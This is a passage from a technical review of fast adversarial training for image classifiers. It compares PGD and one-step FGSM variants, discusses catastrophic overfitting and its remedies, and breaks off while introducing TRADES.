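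PGD-AT probably ran without weight averaging, which keeps a second copy of the weights, because it used less memory than PGD-AT-WA and the simple one-step methods. On CIFAR-10, PGD-AT peaked at 1.30 GB, while the others all peaked at 1.39 or 1.40 GB. The same gap of 0.08 or 0.09 GB appears on the other two datasets. However, a copy of ResNet-18's roughly 11 million weights takes about 0.045 GB, only half of the gap, and memory use doesn't show whether PGD-AT also ran without label smoothing.

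Averaging alone probably isn't worth six points either. When Gowal and colleagues added it to standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 1.41 points. Their network was larger. They also chose the best checkpoint both with and without averaging, so robustness lost late in training had little chance to inflate the gain.

Such a late loss may partly explain the difference here. PGD-AT is more accurate than PGD-AT-WA on unaltered CIFAR-10 images (85.35% against 82.36%) but less accurate under attack. Networks often gain accuracy on unaltered images and lose it under attack when adversarial training goes on too long. In one run in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 78.60% at the best checkpoint to 82.37% at the last, while accuracy under attack fell from 45.81% to 41.73%. Pan and Yao's checkpoint selection should have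 guarded against this, so the explanation is only a suspicion.

The attack is unlikely to explain the gap between the two PGD rows. Their training times were within about 1% of each other, and extra attack steps would probably have made one slower. Averaging, label smoothing and the choice of checkpoint are all part of the outer minimisation. If they explain the gap, outer choices changed robust accuracy two to three times as much as multi-step search did on all three datasets.

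That ratio probably overstates the importance of outer minimisation, because it compares a good PGD recipe with a poor one. If averaging alone adds closer to the 1.41 points from Gowal and colleagues, then multi-step search adds more than averaging on CIFAR-10. The evidence is firmer that poor outer minimisation can cancel the benefit of a strong attack, since PGD-AT took more than three times as long to train as N-FGSM and finished 3.44 points behind it.

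### One-step methods that nearly match PGD

Several one-step methods in the benchmark do better than N-FGSM. On CIFAR-10, NuAT reaches 50.10%, LIET 49.99% and FGSM-PGI 49.89%, all within about half a point of PGD-AT-WA in less than half the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET slightly outperforms PGD-AT-WA, with 19.88% against 19.77%. All of these one-step methods also add a term to the training loss, so their results don't isolate the effect of the attack and can't show that multi-step search adds little.

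FGSM-PGI shows how the two kinds of change get mixed. On the attack side, it remembers what worked before. For each training image it stores an alteration $\delta$ and a running sum $m$ of past gradient signs. In each epoch, it starts the one-step attack from the stored alteration, obtains a new gradient sign $g$, and updates both:

$$m \leftarrow \mu m + g, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\left(\delta + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(m)\right)$$

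The number $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. Over many epochs this works a little like multi-step PGD, with one step per epoch rather than several in a row.

Pan, Li and Yao pointed out in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) that the analogy is imperfect. Training shifts and flips each image at random, so the stored alteration is applied to a slightly different image each time, and moving an image by one pixel changes its gradient. They trained a ResNet-18 and tested whether alterations computed for an original image still worked on shifted and flipped copies. Alterations from FGSM and PGD lost much of their effect, but the stored ones from FGSM-PGI worked about as well on the copies as on the originals. FGSM-PGI had in effect been learning a universal perturbation, a single alteration that raises the loss on many inputs.

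Pan and colleagues therefore tried sharing alterations between images. One version keeps a single alteration for the entire dataset. Another keeps one per class, and a third lets a small auxiliary network assign each image to one of a few dozen or a few hundred. Pan and Yao later included all three in their benchmark, which makes it possible to see how much a more specific starting point is worth:

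| Starting point for the one-step attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alteration for all images (FGSM-UAP) | 49.44% | 25.84% | 18.90% |
| One per class (FGSM-CUAP) | 49.55% | 25.85% | 19.19% |
| One per group of similar images (FGSM-FUAP) | 49.73% | 25.95% | 19.10% |
| One per image (FGSM-PGI) | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |

Tailoring the attack's starting point to each image gains about half a point over using the same one for every image. On Tiny-ImageNet, it also took about four times as much memory, with FGSM-PGI peaking at 18.57 GB compared with 4.58 GB for FGSM-UAP, which shares one starting point.

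All four methods add the same kind of penalty to the training loss. If $\hat{x}$ is the image with its starting alteration and $x_{adv}$ the image after the gradient step, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta, x_{adv}, y) + \lambda \, \|f(x_{adv}) - f(\hat{x})\|_2^2$$

where $f$ gives the network's outputs. The second term discourages the outputs from changing sharply over the length of one attack step. That may help robustness directly, and it may also keep the loss surface flat enough for a single step to remain a good attack. The lead that FGSM-UAP has over N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, 1.67 points, could come from the stored alteration, from the penalty, or from both.

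The benchmark does not include multi-step PGD with the same penalty. If the penalty also improved multi-step PGD by a couple of points, multi-step search would regain its advantage at a higher level of robustness. If it brought no improvement, the penalty's benefit would come mainly from making up for a weak search.

One-step methods are also less dependable when the task changes. NuAT is the best of them on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it reaches only 14.41%, more than 12 points behind PGD-AT-WA and below even plain FGSM. GAT, another one-step method with an added loss term, is 1.34 points behind PGD-AT-WA on CIFAR-10 and 8.44 behind on Tiny-ImageNet. Retuning might narrow these gaps. PGD-AT-WA is first on both CIFAR datasets and a close second on Tiny-ImageNet, with standard deviations of at most 0.17 points. The extra attack steps also reduce the risk of doing much worse on a new dataset,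 a benefit that an average gain on CIFAR-10 doesn't measure.

### "Free" adversarial training

In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues introduced a different method, which they called adversarial training for free. A single backward pass through a network can compute gradients for both the pixels and the weights, but standard PGD training uses only one of them at a time. Free adversarial training uses both. It trains on the same batch several times in a row, each time moving the alteration one step and updating the weights. The attack therefore needs no separate passes for its steps, though each step uses a gradient computed with weights that have since changed.

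In Pan and Yao's benchmark, this takes about as long as one-step training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 44.34% on CIFAR-10, 21.76% on CIFAR-100 and 13.51% on Tiny-ImageNet. On the two CIFAR datasets, it matches the weaker version of PGD training in under a third of the time. But it is three to five points behind N-FGSM on all three datasets, and N-FGSM is no slower.

Repeating each batch also changes the outer minimisation, because consecutive weight updates come from the same images and the network sees fewer different batches for the same amount of computation. So the attack alone may not explain the shortfall. The result shows that several attack steps don't guarantee more robustness than one well-prepared step, but it doesn't show which half of the training causes the shortfall.

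### How many steps are enough?

Earlier experiments had suggested that the benefit of extra PGD steps levels off. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 networks to find out which factors matter in adversarial training. Their baseline was a Wide ResNet (a network with unusually wide layers) with 36 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with PGD-10, cutting the learning rate tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. For most settings, they trained two networks and kept the one that did better on a validation set under PGD-40.

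The final test combined two of AutoAttack's PGD variants, each with 100 steps and five restarts, with a third attack that aims at specific wrong classes and uses 200 steps and ten restarts. On models that others had already tested with AutoAttack, its results agreed with the earlier ones to within a tenth of a point. Ten repetitions of the baseline averaged 50.80% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so differences of a few tenths of a point between single networks mean little.

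Gowal and colleagues settled on 10 attack steps because more brought no significant improvement. Wang and colleagues had also seen little change between 10 and 40 steps. Gowal and colleagues warned that training with fewer than seven steps often produces networks with masked gradients unless it includes special precautions.

Such a limit is plausible given how far an attack can move a pixel. Ten steps of 2 levels can take it across the whole 16-level box, while four can take it only halfway. Four larger steps could also cross the box, but they would follow a curved loss surface less closely. Once an attack can reach every part of the box, extra steps mostly refine the local maximum it has already found, and that refinement seems to add little robustness.

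The advice to use at least seven steps has held up less well. The one-step methods in the FastAT Benchmark in effect combine the special precautions that Gowal and colleagues had in mind, and the better ones work. The lower limit on steps therefore applies to plain PGD, not to adversarial training in general.

### Changing the attack's strength during training

If a fixed number of steps is wasteful, the number could vary during training or from image to image. Both *Amata* and the declining FOSC threshold of Wang and colleagues vary it during training. The declining threshold improves robustness about as much as replacing N-FGSM with PGD does, judging by Pan and Yao's figures, although the networks and tests differ too much for a close comparison.

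Other methods adjust the attack to each image. Friendly adversarial training stops PGD soon after the network misclassifies the altered image, so by design it doesn't train on the most damaging alterations. LAS-AT trains a second network to choose the attack's settings for each image.

These methods are evidence against always making the training attack as strong as possible. It is harder to use them to judge how much search quality matters, because stopping an attack early both worsens the search and gives the network easier examples, which changes what the network learns in the weight update. LAS-AT also adjusts $\epsilon$, so its gains may come from a different perturbation set rather than a better search.

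### Training with a larger $\epsilon$

A larger perturbation set can make an attack "stronger" without improving its search. Gowal and colleagues tried raising the training $\epsilon$ to 8.8/255 and 9.6/255, then repeated both experiments with 500,000 additional unlabelled images, which another classifier had labelled. They used 8/255 for all tests.

| Training $\epsilon$ | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy, with extra images |
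|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 8.8/255 | 51.65% | 58.72% |
| 9.6/255 | 51.81% | 58.77% |

Without extra images, a 10% increase in $\epsilon$ raised robust accuracy by 0.85 points, and doubling the increase to 20% added only 0.16 more. With extra images, the total gain was 0.36 points, not much above the variation between identical runs. The comparison also slightly favours the larger values, because the baseline is an average over ten networks while each of the other figures comes from the better of two, a choice that would add about 0.13 points by chance.

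So the benefit is small, but enlarging $\epsilon$ takes no additional computation, because the number of attack steps stays the same and ten steps of 2 levels can still cross a box 19.2 levels wide. It probably helps because robustness on training images carries over imperfectly to test images, and training against slightly larger alterations leaves some margin. This would fit with the effect being smaller when the network has more training images. Gowal and colleagues saw no similar gain when they enlarged $\epsilon$ with the TRADES loss, possibly because TRADES already trades some accuracy on clean images for robustness.

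### Adding a second norm

Changing the shape of the perturbation set has a far larger effect, at least for a defender who cares about more than one kind of attack. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (May 2026) includes networks trained against one norm and tested against others. Unlike the infinity norm, the 1-norm limits the total size of the changes, so an attacker can concentrate them in a few places.

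With the limits used in these experiments, neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other. The infinity-norm box lets each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change by up to 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 1-norm limit caps the total change at 12, so an attacker could change 24 values by 0.5 each, about 16 times as far as the box permits. But changing every value by the full 8/255 adds up to about 96, eight times the 1-norm limit.

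The training attack was a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with ten steps. For networks trained on both norms, each batch used one of the two, chosen at random. These are the results for PreActResNet-18 with stochastic gradient descent, where the last column counts only images that survived the attacks in all three norms:

| Norm in training | Unaltered images | Infinity norm | 2-norm | 1-norm | All three |
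|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity only | 78.60% | 45.81% | 58.20% | 8.05% | 8.05% |
| 1-norm only | 84.08% | 17.10% | 59.15% | 53.05% | 17.10% |
| Infinity and 1-norm | 79.21% | 40.84% | 64.86% | 52.15% | 40.37% |

A network trained only on the infinity norm has almost no robustness to the 1-norm attack. Adding the 1-norm to training raises its accuracy against that attack by 44 points and lowers its accuracy under the infinity norm by 5 points. More PGD search inside the infinity-norm box could not have produced this gain, because it never reaches the alterations that the 1-norm attack uses. Adding the 1-norm also takes little extra training time. On a much larger network, training took 51 hours and 47 minutes on the infinity norm alone and 51 hours and 59 minutes on both norms.

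Training on the infinity norm and the 1-norm also gave good protection against the 2-norm, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes and was not used in training. The network scored 64.86% against 2-norm attacks, close to the 65.53% it reached when trained on the 2-norm itself. Defenders may therefore not need to train on every norm separately, although this evidence covers only three norms and one dataset.

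Neither a larger network nor a different optimiser closed the gap. Two Wide ResNets trained with stochastic gradient descent on the infinity norm kept about 8% accuracy under the 1-norm attack, and changing the optimiser on PreActResNet-18 raised its accuracy only to about 10%. The type of network mattered more. ViT-B, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, kept 32.59% after training on the infinity norm alone. Adding the 1-norm raised that to 44.78%, while accuracy under the infinity norm fell from 30.97% to 29.64%. For this network, the wider perturbation set added about 12 points under the 1-norm attack instead of 44.

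## When does a weak training attack make robustness collapse?

Training on a one-step attack can produce the false solution that Tramèr and colleagues described, in which the loss surface curves so that the attack fails to find high-loss inputs. The network then trains without hard examples, and its accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to near zero, often within one epoch. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Changing either the attack or the training loss can prevent it, so it is not obvious whether the inner maximisation or the outer minimisation is responsible.

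### How the collapse unfolds

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 during plain FGSM training at 8/255. At first, FGSM was almost as strong an attack as PGD, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

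They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its box. The cosine is 1 for a linear loss, where one step is enough. During the collapse, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

A variant of the earlier one-coordinate example shows why training would favour such a bend. Let an alteration $\delta$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ change the loss by $\delta - c\delta^3$, and let training adjust $c$. The slope at zero is positive for every $c$, so FGSM always moves to $+0.1$.

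| $c$ | Change in loss at FGSM's alteration | Largest change in the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 100 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| 200 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 300 | −0.20 | +0.20 |

Raising $c$ always lowers the loss on FGSM's example. Until $c$ reaches about 130, it also lowers the worst-case loss, so the network becomes more robust. Beyond that, the worst case is at the opposite edge and its loss grows, but FGSM still moves to $+0.1$, so the training loss keeps falling.

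Collapsed networks do have surfaces like this. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths. It resisted a step of 6 brightness levels but failed against a step of 2. The changes that fooled it lay between the original image and the point the training attack usually reached.

FGSM works early in training because a freshly initialised network is close to linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured an alignment of 0.85 before training began. They also reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, so it doesn't require depth. One of the filters had become an edge detector that amplifies fine noise, and setting it to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such a filter in deep networks.

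### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues showed that a detail of the training attack can greatly affect robustness. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, changing only FGSM's starting point and step size, and tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Starting alteration | Step, in brightness levels | Unaltered images | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
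| Zero | 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Left over from the previous batch | 8 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Every row uses one gradient step and about 12 minutes of training. This is some of the strongest evidence that inner maximisation can be decisive, since the attack alone makes the difference between a moderately robust network and one with no robustness.

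The robustness in the middle rows is probably real. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues tested small networks trained with FGSM and with PGD, using an exact verification method that proves no allowed alteration fools the network. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, it certified 96.8% of images for FGSM training and 96.7% for PGD training. They concluded that "defenders don't need strong adversaries during training". That slightly overstates their results, because their own PGD-7 run on CIFAR-10 reached 50.69% robust accuracy, nearly five points above the best FGSM run, though it took 69 minutes.

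They attributed the benefit of the random start to variety. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, so it only produces corners of the box, while a random start also produces points inside. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by forcing PGD-10 to end in a corner during training. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10, so training on corners does no harm if the attack picks good ones.

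They proposed that a random start helps by making the alteration shorter. If the start is uniform in the box and the step has size $\alpha$, the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel after projection is

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

With $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 10$, this gives 7.1 levels instead of plain FGSM's 8, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With $\alpha = 16$, the step size at which Wong and colleagues' training collapsed, it gives exactly 8, so the benefit disappears.

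If length is what matters, a random start shouldn't be necessary. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with plain FGSM and found that shortening the step from 8 brightness levels to 7 raised accuracy under PGD by nine points, from 36.35% to 45.35%. FGSM with a random start reached 45.60%. All three figures come from runs with early stopping, which keeps the weights from before a collapse.

Neither trick removes the problem. The random start raised the largest $\epsilon$ at which training survived from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. It also stops preventing collapse when training runs longer. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), which introduced FGSM-PGI, a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

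Close to the threshold, it is hard to predict which method will fail. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the random-start version collapse after three epochs while plain FGSM survived. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) lists the opposite result for another set of ImageNet runs, with plain FGSM at 0.08% and the random-start version at 16.49%. Wong and colleagues had already noticed that the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs, both choices in the outer minimisation, affect the chance of a collapse.

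### More noise instead of less distance

*Make Some Noise* (2022) introduced N-FGSM, which treats the noise as part of the image. The method adds noise, takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image, and does not clip the result back to the box around the original image. Earlier methods did clip, so they had to keep the noise small, because clipping after a large random move can undo much of the gradient step. Restoring the clipping made FGSM training significantly less robust.

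The change matters most at large $\epsilon$. When Mehouachi and Jabari trained a wide network at $\epsilon = 12/255$, FGSM with an ordinary random start ended with 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM reached 30.17%.

With noise of up to 16 levels in either direction and a step of 8, N-FGSM typically changes a pixel by about 12 levels, 50% more than plain FGSM. It still avoids collapse, so keeping changes small can't be the only way to prevent it. Training on noisy images may itself discourage the sharp bends in the loss that make a single-step attack fail.

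### Fitting the step to the gradient

FGSM moves every pixel equally, whether the loss depends on it strongly or hardly at all. Mehouachi and Jabari argue that this becomes dangerous when a few pixels dominate the gradient $g$. They measure the concentration with a participation ratio, a quantity borrowed from quantum mechanics:

$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

The ratio ranges from 1, when only one pixel value has a nonzero gradient, to the total number of pixel values, when all their gradients have equal magnitude. For $g = (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$, it is about 1.6 out of a possible 4. In the reported runs, the ratio dropped sharply when robustness began to collapse.

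Their replacement, $l^p$-FGSM, takes the best single step under a $p$-norm limit instead of the infinity norm:

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g) \left(\frac{|g|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

As $p$ grows without limit, the attack approaches FGSM, and at $p = 2$ each pixel moves in proportion to its gradient. At $p = 4$, the gradient above gives moves of $0.97\epsilon$ for the first pixel and $0.45\epsilon$ for the others. No fixed $p$ worked well everywhere, because low values gave little robustness and values of 32 or more eventually led to collapse. The method therefore chooses $p$ separately for each image, lowering it when the gradient is concentrated.

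Mehouachi and Jabari also took the FastAT Benchmark's FGSM code and replaced only the attack step. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 37.28% to 46.77% and made training take 2% longer. The 37.28% comes from plain FGSM's best saved checkpoint, so it already excludes the worst of the collapse.

The step's shape may not explain the whole gain, because a $p$-norm limit also shortens the step. At $p = 32$, a CIFAR-10 gradient spread evenly over all pixel values would move each value by only $0.78\epsilon$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion gained a similar nine points by shortening FGSM's step uniformly, although they tested with PGD. Comparing steps of matched length would show how much the shape adds.

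In a second experiment, Mehouachi and Jabari added a noisy start and a penalty on output differences, like the one in FGSM-PGI. With these additions, the $l^p$ step reached 49.62% without collapsing on any seed. The ordinary FGSM step collapsed on one of three seeds and reached 49.34% on the other two. The main benefit of the $l^p$ step was therefore preventing collapse, and it otherwise added little. Without the additions, $l^p$-FGSM still collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100 with the setting chosen for CIFAR-10.

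SORA adjusts the length of the step directly. If $g$ is the gradient where the attack starts, $p$ now stands for its sign, and $g'$ is the gradient at the altered image, then the method tracks a running average $v$ of $p \cdot g' / \|g\|_1$. On a linear loss the two gradients agree and the ratio is 1. The largest step allowed for the next batch is

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max}, \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v}\right)$$

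or simply $\alpha_{\max}$ once $v$ reaches 1. With the published settings, the limit is about 5 brightness levels when $v$ is zero and reaches the cap of 16 once $v$ passes 0.68. Each pixel value then gets a random step between zero and the limit. Training computes both gradients anyway, so the adjustment adds almost no time.

On CIFAR-10 the step size stayed at its cap for almost all of training, so adapting it made little difference. Adaptation mattered much more on PathMNIST, a dataset of medical tissue images. Teymourian and colleagues report that their adaptive method reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 1.90% for N-FGSM and 0.42% for plain FGSM. They also searched for better settings for the competing methods, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without doing much worse on other datasets. N-FGSM's good results on CIFAR-10 evidently don't carry over to every kind of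 image.

They attribute collapse partly to a lack of variety in the attack's step sizes, but their ablation gives this limited support. Removing the random sampling lowered PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 45.35%, whereas removing the adaptive limit lowered it to 17.23%.

### Keeping the gradients aligned

The best-known cure on the training side is the GradAlign penalty, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced. With random noise $\eta$ inside the box, it is a multiple of

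$$1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y), \; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\right)$$

With the penalty, training with plain FGSM did not collapse at any $\epsilon$ tested, up to 32/255, or in runs as long as 200 epochs. Without it, free adversarial training and PGD-2 also collapsed at large enough $\epsilon$, and adding the penalty prevented the collapse of PGD-2 at 16/255. Two attack steps are therefore not always enough to prevent collapse. The attack strength needed depends on $\epsilon$ and on how curved the loss surface is.

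The price is time, because the weight update has to differentiate through a gradient. Mehouachi and Jabari list the benchmark's results alongside their own, which puts changes to the two halves on the same scale:

| Method | What differs from plain FGSM | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | Nothing | 37.28% | 1.00 |
| $l^p$-FGSM | Shape and length of the step | 46.77% | 1.02 |
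| N-FGSM | Noise before the step | 47.77% | 0.97 |
| GradAlign | Training loss | 47.99% | 2.81 |

N-FGSM, which fixes the attack, and GradAlign, which fixes the loss surface, gave nearly the same robustness. Their results vary by about half a point between seeds, so the difference between them is too small to show which is better.

A penalty in the training loss and a random start may even be nearly the same repair. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, tried to simplify GradAlign, which uses such a penalty. They first aligned the network's outputs instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. Then they dropped the alignment and kept only the noise on the image, which is very close to a random start.

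### Sparse attacks and rough losses

Sparse attacks can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) allowed attacks to change 20 pixels per CIFAR-10 image. A model trained with a one-step sparse attack had 0.0% accuracy under a strong ensemble of sparse attacks, compared with 36.2% for one trained with a 20-step attack.

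In the infinity-norm box, a one-step attack often has a good direction but the wrong length, so a scaled-down version still fools a collapsed network. The one-step sparse attack, by contrast, fails because it chooses the wrong pixels. When Zhong and colleagues scaled down their one-step alterations, the accuracy of the network they had trained on 20-pixel attacks never fell below 69.1%, even though the attack ensemble broke it completely. GradAlign and adaptive step sizes, which mostly address length, were ineffective or insufficient.

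Zhong and colleagues studied how the worst-case loss varies with the *weights*. A tiny weight change can move the worst alteration to an entirely different set of pixels, which makes the weight gradient jump. Their bound on the jump grows with the distance between the two alterations, which can be much larger for sparse attacks than for attacks under the usual norms. They smoothed the loss with soft labels, which give some weight to classes other than the correct one (for instance by using the network's earlier predictions), and with a trade-off loss, which mixes the losses on unaltered and altered images.

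| One-step training on sparse attacks | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.0% |
| Trade-off loss | 2.6% |
| Soft labels from earlier predictions | 29.3% |
| Trade-off loss with soft labels from clean images | 31.0% |
| The same, plus soft labels from earlier predictions | 61.4% |
| The same, plus N-FGSM's noise | 63.0% |

Training with 20 steps and the same additions reached 65.5%, but took almost five and a half hours instead of 50 minutes. Changes that were almost all on the training side had closed most of the gap.

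The effect of the attack also depended on the loss. In the fourth row, the attack still maximised cross-entropy. Making it maximise the difference between predictions on clean and altered images raised accuracy from 31.0% to 55.4%. In the last row, the same change lowered accuracy slightly, from 63.0% to 62.6%.

The 20-step attack normally stops as soon as it fools the network. When Zhong and colleagues removed that rule, 20-step training collapsed too, and the weight gradients grew very large. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that collapse simply results from too few attack steps, since stopping the attack early made training safer.

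### A drift that the training loss barely registers

More recently, Pan (2026) looked for the failure in the weights. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan retrained the FastAT Benchmark's plain FGSM method on CIFAR-10 and saved both the current weights and their running average every 100 batches, or roughly a quarter of an epoch.

Robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 on three seeds. Over 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00. With averaged weights, accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 44–46%.

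There was some warning, since measurements at a finer resolution showed the cosine falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before robustness collapsed. Testing with a short multi-step attack would have missed the collapse, because accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 fell.

About 16% of the images that were robust at the start failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and the network tended to have only a small margin for the correct class on these. This fits an experiment in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who split each batch into four groups by the network's confidence and doubled $\epsilon$ to 16/255 for one group at a time. Robustness collapsed when they doubled it for the least confident group, but not for the most confident. Their remedy reduces $\epsilon$ for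 uncertain images and adjusts the labels of misclassified ones, so it changes both the inner maximisation and the outer minimisation.

Pan then recomputed the FGSM attack at points along the straight line from the averaged weights $\bar{w}$ to the current weights $w$, given by $\bar{w} + a(w - \bar{w})$ with $a$ between 0 and 1. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the line and was no lower at the collapsed end. Along the paths to collapsed weights, accuracy under PGD-10 dropped by 69–77%. Pan concludes that the weights drift out of the robust region in directions that barely change the training loss, so minimising that loss does almost nothing to bring them back.

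The flatness may be a little less striking than the 7.5% change makes it seem. The benchmark uses strong label smoothing, which moves 40% of each label's weight away from a pure one-class target. Perfect predictions then have a loss of about 1.4, and uniform guessing has a loss of 2.3. If Pan's loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change covers a noticeable part of the gap between them.

A bigger reservation is that Pan measured the loss with FGSM, the attack that was failing. The loss on PGD's examples would almost certainly rise along the same path, because accuracy on them fell by more than two-thirds. The measured loss stays flat because FGSM no longer finds the perturbations that would raise it, so Pan's result depends on the attack as much as on the weights.

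### Resetting the weights

If the averaged weights stay robust while the current weights drift, copying them over the current weights should undo the damage. Pan's rule does this when PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. The drop never exceeded 6.5 points in runs without a collapse, and it was at least 9.6 points in the first bad epoch of every collapse.

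The timing of the reset was critical. In two runs that were identical up to epoch 18, a detector threshold of 8 points triggered the reset in time, and training finished at 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 points triggered it one epoch later, when the averaged weights had already absorbed some of the drift, and training finished at 7.94%. A reset at epoch 18 with no detector gave 49.99%, so the recovery comes from the averaged weights rather than the detector.

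These runs did not use plain FGSM training. Pan applied the resets to a one-step method whose loss has two extra terms that penalise differences between the outputs on clean and altered images. Its final accuracies under AutoAttack match or exceed those of multi-step training, in about half the time:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan's one-step method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
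| PGD-AT-WA | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

The resets explain only part of this. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet no reset occurred, so the loss accounts for those scores. On CIFAR-10, two of the four runs without the rule collapsed to about 7.5%, and none of the four runs with it did, but the rule acted in only one of those four. Chance probably explains the absence of a second collapse, since Pan found that small changes to the random numbers alter which runs collapse. The rule also cannot catch every collapse. In one collapsed run, accuracy under PGD-10 stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test set disappeared.

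The reset fails for plain FGSM training. It gave 38.34%, barely above the 37.28% that the benchmark reports without it, and a gentler continuous pull towards the average gave 0.00%. With no limit on how often it could act, the rule fired 68 times in 100 epochs. According to Pan, plain FGSM pushes the weights in a consistent direction, which eventually drags the average along, while the extra loss terms suppress that push.

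### Does a training-side cure put the cause on the training side?

Robustness collapses only when the loss surface is curved and the attack fails to find strong adversarial examples because of that curvature. Removing either condition stops the collapse, so a fix to the inner maximisation or the outer minimisation doesn't show that the cause lies there. GradAlign adds a penalty to the training loss, but its success is still partly evidence that the quality of the attack matters, because the penalty keeps FGSM accurate.

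Interventions made after a collapse are more informative because they show what keeps the network collapsed. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) ran plain FGSM training without a random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network recovered each time and ended up robust. Pan instead kept the attack and repeatedly restored better weights, but plain FGSM kept collapsing. The two experiments used different training set-ups, so the contrast isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the attack is the main cause of collapse in plain FGSM training.

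A weak attack alone doesn't explain every collapse. With Pan's extra loss terms, resets worked even though the attack still took one step, and in the sparse setting even 20 steps failed until the attack stopped early. There the roughness of the loss seems to contribute to the collapse on its own, and a stronger search may make it worse.

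## How much do the training loss and the attack objective change robustness?

An attack of about ten steps usually avoids the collapses described above. The remaining choices are which function the attack maximises and which function the weight update minimises. Standard adversarial training uses cross-entropy for both. Replacing it in either role typically changes robust accuracy by one to three percentage points, and changing the training loss has the somewhat larger and more consistent effect. The best-known alternatives are TRADES, which changes both functions, and MART, which changes only the training loss.

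### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors that a network makes under attack into two kinds. The natural error is the share of images that it misclassifies even without an alteration. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie so close to a decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, that an allowed alteration can cross it. The robust error is their sum:

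$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

Reducing either natural error or robust error can increase the other. In an example from the paper, the inputs lie on a line and the correct class alternates between strips of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that classifies every input correctly has no natural error, but every input is within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same class is wrong half the time, but no alteration changes its answer, so its robust error is 50%.

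Gradient methods cannot minimise a count of errors, because the count jumps instead of changing smoothly. Zhang and colleagues derived a smooth upper bound and turned it into a training objective. In its usual form, the objective for one image is

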